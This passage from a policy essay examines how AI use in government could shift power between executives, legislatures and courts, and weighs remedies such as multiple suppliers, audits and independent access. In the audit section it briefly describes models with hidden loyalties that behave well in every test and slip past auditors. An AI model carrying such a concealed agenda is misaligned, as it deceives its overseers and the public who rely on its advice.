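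Slow diffusion is therefore a good reply to predictions of an imminent AI-enabled coup, which would require armies and ministries to rebuild themselves around AI. It is less effective against worries about slanted advice and shared errors, which require only that busy officials use chatbots. It is also a weak reply to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is about gradual change. Slow change would give institutions time to respond, but only if someone noticed the change.

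### Could AI strengthen the weaker side?

AI could also spread power. Parliaments, courts and opposition parties usually have far fewer analysts than the government they are supposed to check. Suppose a ministry has 500 analysts and the committee that scrutinises it has five. If AI doubles everyone's output, the ministry's advantage stays at 100 to 1. If AI instead gives the ministry and the committee the equivalent of 50 extra analysts each, the advantage falls to 10 to 1.

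AI might instead spread power more evenly. A committee with five analysts could not read 10,000 consultation replies, but now it can sort them with software and check a sample in a day. In several experiments, AI also gave the most help to the people who started out weakest, such as less creative writers of short stories. An opposition party could use a model to find the unstated assumptions in a budget, a court could use one to search a long case file, and a small laboratory could use one in place of a programmer it can't afford. But results for individuals may not hold for institutions, and nobody has measured whether AI has made a legislature or an opposition party more effective.

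Parliaments also lack information, not only analysis, and a committee can't analyse documents that the government won't release. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* mentions that Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress for information, and to work with it on their replies. Even with an excellent AI adviser, a congressional committee might not learn enough about how a supplier had configured the government's model.

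Access can also be unequal by design. If Albania's AI assistants for governing-party members of parliament work as planned, the party that already controls the ministries will also get faster briefings during debates.

### Several suppliers, audits and equal access

Using several suppliers is the most popular remedy, and it works best against a company that raises prices or withdraws its model. It does little about errors that the suppliers' models share. It can also make a ruler stronger, because a government with several interchangeable suppliers can drop any that refuses a request. Hegseth made this point when he remarked on the department's other suppliers. The public therefore needs some other protection from the government, which could be a law that applies to all suppliers equally, so that no company loses business by refusing what the law forbids.

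Audits can find a slant that shows up in the answers. An auditor could ask a model the same question about rents 100 times, changing only the party of the minister asking, and count how often the recommendation changes. Hidden loyalties are much harder to find, since a system that has one may behave well in every test. As with AI scientists, auditors would probably need to see more than the finished output, including the training data and the developer's records. Suppliers will object that this exposes trade secrets, and governments will object that it exposes classified work. A reasonable compromise would be for the legislature to choose an auditor who has security clearance and must report publicly on what she was refused.

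Giving every branch of government equal access to AI costs little compared with the other remedies. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, announced an agreement to offer Claude to the executive, Congress and the courts. This arrangement proved weak six months later, when the president ordered agencies to drop Anthropic and the GSA suspended the company's models on its shared AI platform. A parliament or court that wants to check the executive should have its own contract and budget that the executive cannot cancel, and its own record of prompts that the executive cannot read.

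A legislature should probably choose a different model from the executive's, even though models share many errors. More importantly, it should keep some people who can do the work without a model. If the housing ministry's model assumes that landlords won't raise rents, a committee that asks a similar model may get the same assumption in different words, but an analyst could test it by phoning twenty landlords.
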